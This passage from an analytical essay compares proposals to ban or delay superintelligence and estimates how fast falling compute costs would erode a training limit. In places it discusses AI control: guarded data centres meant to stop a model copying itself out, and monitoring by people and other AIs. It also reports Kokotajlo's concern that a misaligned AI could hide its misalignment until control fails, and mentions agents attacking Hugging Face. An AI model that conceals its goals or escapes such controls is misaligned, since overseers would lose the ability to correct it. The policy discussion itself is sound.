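Governments would also keep unusual powers for decades, as Matthew Barnett feared when he argued against an indefinite pause. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. But they also consider an aligned superintelligence an unlikely result of the present course, so their reply should be most persuasive to readers who are more optimistic about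 alignment than they are.

### Where the authors think it could fail

Under the plan, AI chips would still exist, so a country that openly broke the agreement could use them. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in under four months. The authors considered destroying the chips and dismantling the factories that make them. A cheating country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and because the world would lose the benefits of the chips.

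A country may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it has to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. A country in a hurry to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply, so the draft lets members respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. These threats could deter a small country, but they are much less convincing between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and lead the world in AI. The draft leaves out a stronger safeguard that its authors mention, in which each of the two would install switches that let the other permanently shut down its clusters.

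The plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring large training runs, and the authors see early signs that this is changing. OpenAI's o-series models do better when they use more computing on each answer, which a cap on training doesn't restrict. An entirely different approach to AI could need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would be very hard for an intelligence agency to notice.

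Delay makes all of this worse. More chips spread around the world, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. A government that knew inspectors were coming in a year could build one before they arrived. Models also improve. In August 2025, the authors thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could let people run those models freely and watch only for training. Once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors would need to know what everyone was using it for, and the authors think that might be impossible.

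They claim only that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, and they acknowledge that the political will to do so didn't exist. Even if governments adopted it, their leaders might one day suspect that a secret project was close to succeeding. They would then have to choose between trusting the ban and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

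### A treaty without numbers

Other campaigners propose less detailed treaties. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, thinks governments could enforce a ban because a handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and satellites can see large data centres. He says members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against a country outside the treaty that tried to build superintelligence, but he doesn't mention military strikes.

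He also doesn't propose a FLOP limit, a number of chips, restrictions on research or conditions for ending the ban. Leaving these out helps politically, because people who would argue for years about whether to allow eight chips or sixteen can all support a prohibition. He points out that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, already back the call for one. But without these details his proposal has no answer to falling costs, although he takes them as seriously as any critic does. He warns that within a few years superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build it.

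Miotti's solution is to act before monitoring becomes impossible. But a treaty that restricts only large data centres would barely delay that. To delay it substantially, he would need something like the research restrictions in MIRI's draft.

His essay also gives a reason to doubt the draft's focus on training. He reports that in April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. If a model can do serious damage simply by running, a treaty signed now must also cover existing models, which the draft mostly leaves alone.

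Miotti cites nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945, as evidence that rival powers can cooperate on a dangerous technology. But a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it, and efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons have been less successful than efforts to prevent their use. Scher and colleagues note that the non-proliferation treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got the bomb.

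## The case for a shorter delay that allows for falling costs

Some people who want to restrain AI agree with the critics that nobody can hold back superintelligence for long. They would settle for a delay of a few years, or perhaps a decade, and would write the rules expecting enforcement to get harder as computing costs fall.

### How long a coalition could hold

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, published an essay in March 2026 on capability restraint, his term for slowing or steering AI development so that safety research can keep up. He guesses that a large group of committed countries could control computing well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI "at least for a few years", and possibly for a good while longer. The group could tighten its limits as algorithms improved.

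Carlsmith doubts that the agreement could hold for decades, because many actors could develop AI unsafely and a new leader might withdraw a country from it. But he worries most about research on algorithms. The United States might be able to confirm that China isn't building data centres, and could attack one if it had to. It would have much more trouble finding a secret team improving algorithms on chips the inspectors had missed. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could stop such research at home, since governments already outlaw some dangerous work on pathogens. But to be sure that no one was doing it in other countries, governments would need surveillance that he finds much scarier than tracking chips.

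Suspicion could also shorten the agreement. If no country can check whether the others have stopped working on algorithms, each may assume they haven't and carry on in secret, even if all of them fear the result. A government that expects the agreement to fail this way has a reason to cheat early or never sign. Carlsmith calculates that a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years at recent rates, though he expects research to slow during a pause.

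Still, he thinks the first few years are the most valuable, because safety researchers would solve the easiest problems first. If so, a ban that failed after five years could provide much of the benefit of one that lasted thirty.

Carlsmith also disputes the assumption that rivals will always race. Suppose a government believes there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the government does better to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. A situation where both race and one where both go slowly can therefore each be stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

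The example works only if both governments believe numbers like these, and Carlsmith accepts that a leader who dismisses the danger would race regardless. A government that takes the danger seriously might still build an AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allows, hoping to gain an advantage without causing a disaster.

Carlsmith would have developers advance in stages and show at each one that the next is safe enough, rather than pause once for a long time and then resume the race. Officials would keep weighing the risk of going ahead against the downsides of waiting, and might relax the standard if illegal projects were catching up.

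An international body approving each stage would need to see how an American system works to judge whether it is safe, and some of the body's staff might be reporting to Beijing. Any method that leaked would help secret projects and shorten the time the agreement could last. One way around this is for everyone to share their methods openly, but Carlsmith expects the leading country's security officials to find that very hard to accept.

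### A ceiling that rises

Open sharing is central to the most detailed plan for a shorter delay, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group calls the new scenario Plan A because it recommends this course, though it doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

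The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and gives the team's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator.

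So far the plan resembles MIRI's draft treaty, but MIRI would then prohibit large training runs, while the AI Futures Project would let companies keep training models under a ceiling on capability. From the early 2030s the two countries raise the ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The governments don't let anyone go further until they are very confident that the systems are aligned, which happens around 2040 in the story.

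Even with this slowdown, the economy would change quickly. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, countries would limit their economies to doubling once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. The rest would live well on a dividend paid to every citizen.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly, speaking for himself rather than the team:

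- The agreement could collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the arms treaties between the United States and Russia finally expired in 2026.
- A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a decisive military AI after somewhat more than a decade.
- Once better chips and algorithms let someone train a dangerous system on the sort of hardware a university owns, no country could be sure that its rivals weren't doing so.
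- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue while the world waited for an AI that might help prevent them.

Alexander almost completely accepts the objection that improving chips and algorithms mean a ban would only delay superintelligence. He thinks stopping the improvement could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown, so he wants to use the available years before they run out. His arms-control example is weaker than it looks, because by his own account those treaties held for a few decades, which is roughly how long MIRI's authors want their ban to last.

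### Better algorithms, published

Readers disagree about whether Plan A slows research on algorithms at all. One commenter on the announcement complained that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding a method so efficient that superintelligence would run on modest hardware. Another called this overstated and quoted passages to the contrary.

The text partly supports both views. The authors want most progress to come from larger training runs, and they expect governments to examine new methods and sometimes agree to ban them. They also want regulators to push companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed for particular chips. But they don't try to stop ideas from spreading. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, and the authors acknowledge that a new approach to AI would go straight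 to any secret project. So the plan would slow the discovery of better algorithms but not their spread.

The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the publication rule the "beating heart" of the plan. The rule is partly meant to slow discovery, because a company that has to hand each improvement to its competitors has less reason to pay for it. The AI Futures Project sees the lost investment as an advantage, and accepts that some progress on algorithms is inevitable because alignment research produces it as a side effect.

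It's not obvious that publication would slow algorithmic progress. Scientists like to publish, and AI advanced quickly during years when companies gave away many of their best ideas. An interviewer reported that one of the authors, Romeo Dean, found this argument persuasive and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

That depends heavily on regulators. One sceptical reader imagined an American agency with 200 staff trying to decide whether an Indian company's slightly smoother chatbot contained a dangerous advance. In that scenario, everybody had copied the method by the time the agency decided. The reader doubted that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, and preferred to control chips and factories because they are physical objects.

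A related reason the authors favour progress through chips is that it is easier to reverse than progress in algorithms. If the deal broke down after ten years, the world would have far more computing than at the start, and a renewed race would go much faster. They therefore want each side to be able to destroy the data centres built since the agreement, which would return the world to roughly its earlier position. But bombing a data centre wouldn't erase what researchers have learned and published about algorithms.

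### Staying ahead of hidden projects

Under a fixed limit, law-abiding developers lose the head start that Pilz and colleagues count on for defence. Plan A lets the monitored companies keep improving their AI, which makes it harder for a secret project to catch up.

The AI Futures Project illustrates this with a scenario in which a Chinese project has hidden about 500,000 H100-equivalents from inspectors. At the start of 2029, the world has around 200 million, and about half are used for AI research. The lawful developers together therefore have about 200 times as much computing for research as the secret project. The secret project can copy their published algorithms but not their chips, and the authors think chips matter most. If the secret project eventually built an AI as good as a human expert, such systems would already be on sale all over the world.

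On these assumptions, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would stay hidden and move fast enough to win. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also depends on there being no breakthrough that makes large numbers of chips unnecessary. A reply in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that such breakthroughs have been rare, and that nothing in the plan would make them more common. Past rarity is reasonable evidence that a breakthrough is unlikely in any single year, but weaker evidence that none will happen in the more than ten years the plan has to last.

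A reader asked why governments that could agree on all this wouldn't just destroy the chip factories. The team answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a country with 100,000 hidden chips might gain a decisive advantage if everyone else had stopped. The same chips would give it little advantage if everyone else had advanced AI. The reader replied that a secret AI slightly smarter than the rest could be more dangerous in a world full of data centres and robots, because it would have a great deal to seize. Without them, it would have to build everything first, where spies and satellites could see it.

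I don't think either side can settle this by argument alone, because it depends on how easily a hidden AI could take over other people's machines.

### Whether the controlled advance is the danger

The most direct criticism of Plan A is that it could cause the disaster it is meant to postpone. Governments would create a huge number of AIs as clever as the best human experts and publish the methods for improving them. One reader doubted that, after ten years of this, people would still be able to choose whether to hand over power. The AIs could also start improving themselves, which would bring superintelligence years earlier than planned.

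The plan relies on what researchers call control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections too slow to carry a copy of them out, and other AIs and people would watch what they did. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one.

The team replied to the reader that if control failed below the level of top experts, governments should pause at whatever lower level it still worked. If alignment took more than a couple of years to solve, the pause would have to be longer.

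This is a sensible rule if people can tell where control stops working before they pass that point, but Kokotajlo himself gives a reason they might not. Rodriguez asked him why companies couldn't fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI was expected to do after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face that month. He answered that a clever, misaligned AI might realise it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needed to. Raising the ceiling would then look safe until people had passed the point where control stops working.

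Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, he thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he describes the plan as "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Overall, he expects nobody to solve these problems in time.

### An extra year or two

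Dario Amodei wants a much shorter delay. In January 2026 he called substantially slowing AI untenable, but in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* he asked for "an extra year or two". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

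Falling costs would hardly undermine a delay this short. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years, and a developer with a few hundred times less computing power than the leaders would still be well behind. But a year or two may not be enough time to align a superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. Outside evaluators would make it easier to see what a company was doing, but they wouldn't slow it down by themselves.

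### Where they part from a decades-long ban

How long a delay people want depends heavily on who they expect to do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people of present-day intelligence can solve the problem, and would use the delay to make some people smarter. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because someone has to invent the methods and the enhanced people have to exist before they can start the research. He would rather have AI systems do it, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Kokotajlo also thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans working alone, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people might finish in a few years.

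A short delay therefore requires AIs far more capable than MIRI's draft would let anyone train. If those AIs do honest work, a ban that prevented their training would waste the years it gained. If they can't be trusted, the short delay ends with the problem unsolved and much more dangerous AIs in the world.

The plans also differ on research, which MIRI would restrict and the AI Futures Project would publish. The AI Futures Project favors publication because it expects secrets to leak and wants the public and rival governments to see what companies are building. Publishing does little harm if progress depends mostly on large numbers of chips, but it could be fatal if one published idea made those chips unnecessary.

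One contributor to the scenario takes a middle position and would keep much of Plan A but restrict the supply of chips instead of expanding it. The contributor thinks this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years without stopping research on algorithms. Restricting chips would slow that research too, because researchers need computing for experiments.

Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved in 2040, so in the worst case it too would require a ban lasting decades. By then governments would have better verification tools, but they would also have to guard far more chips, contend with better public algorithms and control a vast workforce of expert-level AIs.

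## How fast the cost of a given capability falls, and how long a compute limit would hold

MIRI plans for a ban that lasts decades, and the AI Futures Project plans for a delay of about ten years. How realistic these plans are depends largely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates range from about 1.3-fold to about 60-fold a year. A fixed limit on training compute could hold for decades at the low end of that range, but could fail within two years at the high end.

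### Measured rates

The price of chips is the less disputed half of the problem. Steven Byrnes (2026) reports in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, finds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. This is the same as prices falling by about 23% a year. If prices fell by 30% a year, a dollar would buy 1.43 times as many. The calculations below use 1.43, which slightly favours the critics of a ban, and also give the result for 1.3 where the difference matters.

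Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. For what became the standard estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered the test results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for the error *L* that a model makes when it predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. The researchers treated better methods as multiplying *N* and *D* each by its own fixed factor every year, and estimated both factors from the data. A training run takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so the product of the two factors is the yearly saving in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a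 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The study left out everything developers do to a model after pre-training, the long first stage of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data. He also takes seriously a criticism by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given moment. That assumption is clearly false, and correcting for it could make the growth as much as nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study.

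A newer estimate covers a much wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, and gave each model a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating *k* required models that differed only in how much compute went into them. Twelve were available, from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

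Taken separately, the first two Llama families showed improvements of fivefold and fourfold a year. Llama 3.1 showed a twentyfold improvement, which the researchers couldn't explain. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

The highest estimate comes from a supporter of a ban. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) thought that twelve models were too few to rely on, and used a simpler method based on an index that averages ten common tests. For each level on the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of these lines showed the training compute needed falling about 60-fold a year, and the median showed 16-fold. The upper figure that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window* matches this average.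 After considering other evidence, Scher estimates a rate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

The slopes of his lines range from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold, depending on the capability level. One cause is that the first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first in his data to reach one of the higher levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with much less compute about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. But dropping the most suspicious models only lowered his average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

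A critic in the comments also objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on these tests, and that reasoning models get better scores by doing more computing each time they answer, which shifts computing from training to use. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. Scher and the critic then forecast how much the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall by 29 September 2026. Scher predicted about 20-fold, and the critic about 13-fold.

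The cost of using a model has fallen more slowly than Scher's figures would suggest. He quotes another 2025 paper, by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that the price of a given level of test performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and for cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms. Although this measures the cost of using models rather than training them, Scher counts it as a small reason to expect a lower rate.

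Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess could easily change from day to day. Most of these estimates put the yearly fall at severalfold, and the data don't support a much more precise figure.

### From yearly rates to years

Let *a* be the yearly gain from algorithms and *h* the yearly gain from hardware. The cost of a given capability falls by a factor of *a* × *h* each year, so a fall by a factor of *K* takes

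years = ln *K* / ln(*a* × *h*)

This is the earlier formula for the life of a limit, with the yearly change split into its two causes.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. For the same result to cost $100,000, which a small company or a fairly rich person could afford, the price has to fall 10,000-fold. With *h* at 1.43, the formula gives about 6.3 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, 4.3 years if they improve sixfold, and 26 years if they don't improve. With *h* at 1.3, the three answers are 6.8, 4.5 and 35 years.

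Most of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms. In the 6.3-year case, they cut the cost about 1,000-fold, while cheaper chips cut it only about tenfold. If chip prices never fell again, the same drop would take 8.4 years, but if algorithms stopped improving, it would take almost twenty years longer than the original 6.3.

Actual prices give a rough check on the formula. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and a project called nanochat can now match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes calculates that this is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year from chips and algorithms together. At that pace, the billion-dollar run would take ten years to reach $100,000. The cost of the image-labelling program mentioned earlier fell faster, by about 3.8-fold a year, and at that pace the run would take seven years. Both programs are tiny by current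 standards, but they suggest that the formula's faster estimates are too fast.

Only better algorithms weaken a limit fixed in FLOP, so the rate of hardware improvement, *h*, doesn't affect how long it holds. MIRI's draft would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. If nobody lowered the limit, a legal run could match today's largest runs once algorithms became 100 times more efficient. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency grew threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold, and 11 years at 1.5-fold.

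Carlsmith does the same calculation for a hidden rival, using the eight-month halving time and supposing that the leader has paused. A rival with 10% of the leader's compute needs a tenfold gain, which takes 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A rival with 1% needs a hundredfold gain, which takes 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. So his figures of a little over two years and about four and a half years are correct, but they depend on the halving time, which is uncertain. At 5 months per halving, the two rivals would catch up in about 17 and 33 months. At 14 months per halving, they would need almost four years and almost eight years. At Scher's 20-fold gain a year, they would need only nine months and 18 months.

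The calculation also assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A rival that started 61 times less efficient would need about four more years at the eight-month rate, unless it stole or was given the better methods. It would also have to improve its algorithms on its own as fast as the whole industry did when researchers published openly and companies ran huge experiments.

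### Matching a known capability

The measured rates are for capabilities that some model has already shown. Scher distinguishes this catch-up progress, which can be measured directly, from progress at the frontier. Frontier progress is much harder to measure because it requires guessing what old methods would have achieved with far more compute. He gives two main reasons why catching up might be quicker: a developer that knows something is possible will try harder and may pick up the method, and an existing model can produce training material for later models.

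The second reason, distillation, can save a lot of compute. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's performance and took 3% of the compute. But distillation doesn't take anyone past the best model they can copy. Ho points out that if nobody had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation would reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without allowing a run of that size to reach new ones.

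If a ban stopped frontier AI at its current level, costs would probably fall quickly at first, while smaller developers copied what already exists, and then more slowly, because nobody would have a better model to learn from. Scher's 16- to 60-fold figure is therefore a good reason to expect that today's best capabilities will soon be cheap, but a poor guide to how soon someone could build superintelligence under a ban.

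Small models already trail large ones by surprisingly little on tests. In Scher's main data, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was the first model to reach 25 on the index, in July 2024. A year later, a version of EXAONE 4.0 with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to store on a phone, had reached the same level. The commenter who pointed out this model couldn't explain its result, and its test scores may exaggerate what it can do. Even if a phone can run such a model, it doesn't have the computing power to train one.

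A rough calculation suggests when people could match today's largest training runs at home. A single H100 performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, and those runs need about 3,000 times that. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over seven years, running one H100 for a year would be enough. By then, the equivalent of an H100 would cost between $2,300 and $4,600, down from about $31,000. With the sixteen H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft lets people keep without monitoring, a year-long run would be enough in under five years. If today's largest runs don't produce superintelligence, neither would these, but they would match models that can already be dangerous.

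### Gains that came from bigger runs

Some evidence suggests that much of the measured progress didn't come from new algorithms. The 2024 study implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, replaced its improved parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. For most parts, the increase was less than twofold. Even after adding other inventions from published research, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

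The rest seems to have come from inventions that save more compute as training runs get bigger. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind almost all current language models. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the amount of compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was less than the largest runs used. They could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2017. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

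Byrnes shows why the usual method of measuring algorithmic efficiency misleads. In his example, developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and invent nothing more until 2025, while their training runs keep growing. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with scale, the method would show a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though nobody improved an algorithm after 2018.

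A compute limit would stop this kind of gain, because nobody could legally train at a larger scale. Progress could still come from new inventions and better data. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, the core methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a fixed FLOP limit would take nearly 18 years to weaken by a factor of 100, and the cost of a billion-dollar run would take about 15 years to fall to $100,000. This is the most favourable evidence in the debate for supporters of a long ban.

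Byrnes also disputes Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. That would be a 16,000-fold improvement over seven years, and Byrnes can't see where it would have come from. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they run less efficiently together, and fixes the problem, Amodei may count the fix as algorithmic progress when the only real change is more chips. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows the subject far better.

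However, the 30% figure leaves out data, which is a large omission. Companies spend billions of dollars on better training data, and Ho thinks this explains much of the progress in models over a year when training compute barely grew. In the GPT-2 example, Byrnes attributes the 600-fold saving to roughly 6-fold from cheaper chips, 2.5-fold from making fuller use of the chips, 5-fold from better learning methods, and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations in a run, and together they give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a FLOP limit would have to be lowered 100-fold over nearly nine years to keep blocking the same capability. Byrnes offers the breakdown as plausible but hasn't tested it.

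A weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' work is that it extends results from experiments using between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP. Ho calls this heroic extrapolation and worries that how much an invention depends on scale might itself change at larger scales. Their results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, well below his guess of tenfold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* is consistent with their results. It attributes frontier progress mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5. It found the largest effects of better methods below the frontier, where people could keep working under a ban.

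A compute limit might also slow research on algorithms. Many promising ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so developers need large experiments to tell which ideas work at scale. A limit would prevent those experiments. Carlsmith expects progress on algorithms to slow for this reason and because fewer people would work on it.

But he also points out that AI systems could do the research and speed it up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether this could become a self-sustaining acceleration while the amount of computing and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In his model, AI has to both take over a larger share of research tasks and do more research with the same computing. Either improvement can sustain an acceleration only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the gain. He estimated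 that doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by slightly more than two, but the true figure could be well below or well above that. Acceleration happened in 49% of his simulations.

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether progress accelerated depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all his other inputs combined. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates accelerated, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. So AI researchers would be most likely to speed up the erosion of a limit in the cases where it already erodes quickly. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which a ban would cut, so it probably overstates the danger for a world with a strict ban. Ho also thinks compute will probably hold back an explosion, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold within a year once AI has automated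 research, which would end almost any limit.

### What physics allows

If governments stopped progress in algorithms but not in chips, the cost of the billion-dollar run would take 26 to 35 years to fall to $100,000. This assumes chips can keep getting cheaper for that long, and there are physical reasons to doubt it.

Electricity is one limit on how far the cost can fall. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 20 gigawatt-hours, or roughly $2 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for such a run cost about $70 million. If chips became free but used as much energy as now, the cost would fall only about 35-fold. For a billion-dollar run to fall to $100,000, even free chips would have to be nearly 300 times more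 energy-efficient.

The human brain is evidence that some of this is possible. If the earlier figures of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 12 watts are right, the brain is about 60 times as efficient as an H100. But estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, so this comparison is unreliable. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a much lower floor on energy use. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat. An H100 uses roughly 240 million times that for each operation, but an operation erases many bits, perhaps several hundred, so the room for improvement is closer to a millionfold. If efficiency improved as fast as price has recently, chips would take 40 to 50 years to reach that floor.

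Real transistors will stop improving long before that, because they need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and much of a chip's energy goes into moving data. Nobody knows how much of the millionfold improvement engineers will achieve. A 300-fold improvement is plausible but far from guaranteed, so a ban that stopped progress in algorithms might hold for more than 35 years against a rich individual. Hardware efficiency doesn't change how much computation a FLOP limit allows.

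### How much compute superintelligence needs

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, though the discussion so far has treated the amount as known. Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP haven't produced it, so today's methods probably need more than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, which would make them about 3,000 times larger by 2030. The table shows how many years a limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would last for three amounts of compute that superintelligence might require with today's methods.

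| Compute needed with today's methods | Algorithms gain 1.3× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (today's largest runs) | 18 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 35 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (the largest runs of 2030, if growth continues) | 48 years | 11 years | 7 years | 4.2 years |

Raising the requirement 3,000-fold, from the top row to the bottom, makes the limit last less than three times as long, while slowing progress from 20-fold to 1.3-fold makes it last more than eleven times as long. A mistake about the rate therefore matters much more than a mistake about the requirement. This strengthens the case for slowing research, because reducing *a* adds more time than lowering the limit.

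The table is too optimistic about how long a limit would hold, because Barnett argues that a regime also has to stop weaker systems that could speed up AI research and so produce dangerous successors. Such a system might take much less compute than superintelligence, and today's largest training runs may be close to that amount. The table is also too pessimistic in assuming that no government ever lowers the limit.

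Estimates of what is needed have been wrong before. One of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, originally had a median date of around 2050. Ho reports the argument that this was more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how fast software would improve.

Byrnes expects language models to give way to a different kind of AI that doesn't depend on large amounts of training data. He expects this AI to need "very little compute" to get from an untrained start to human-level ability. One of his essays describes this as a brain in a box in a basement. The main evidence is the brain, and Matthew Barnett's estimate of about 10²⁴ FLOP also rests on a comparison with it. If Byrnes is right, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might already be too high, and enforcing a low enough limit would mean inspecting ordinary computers.

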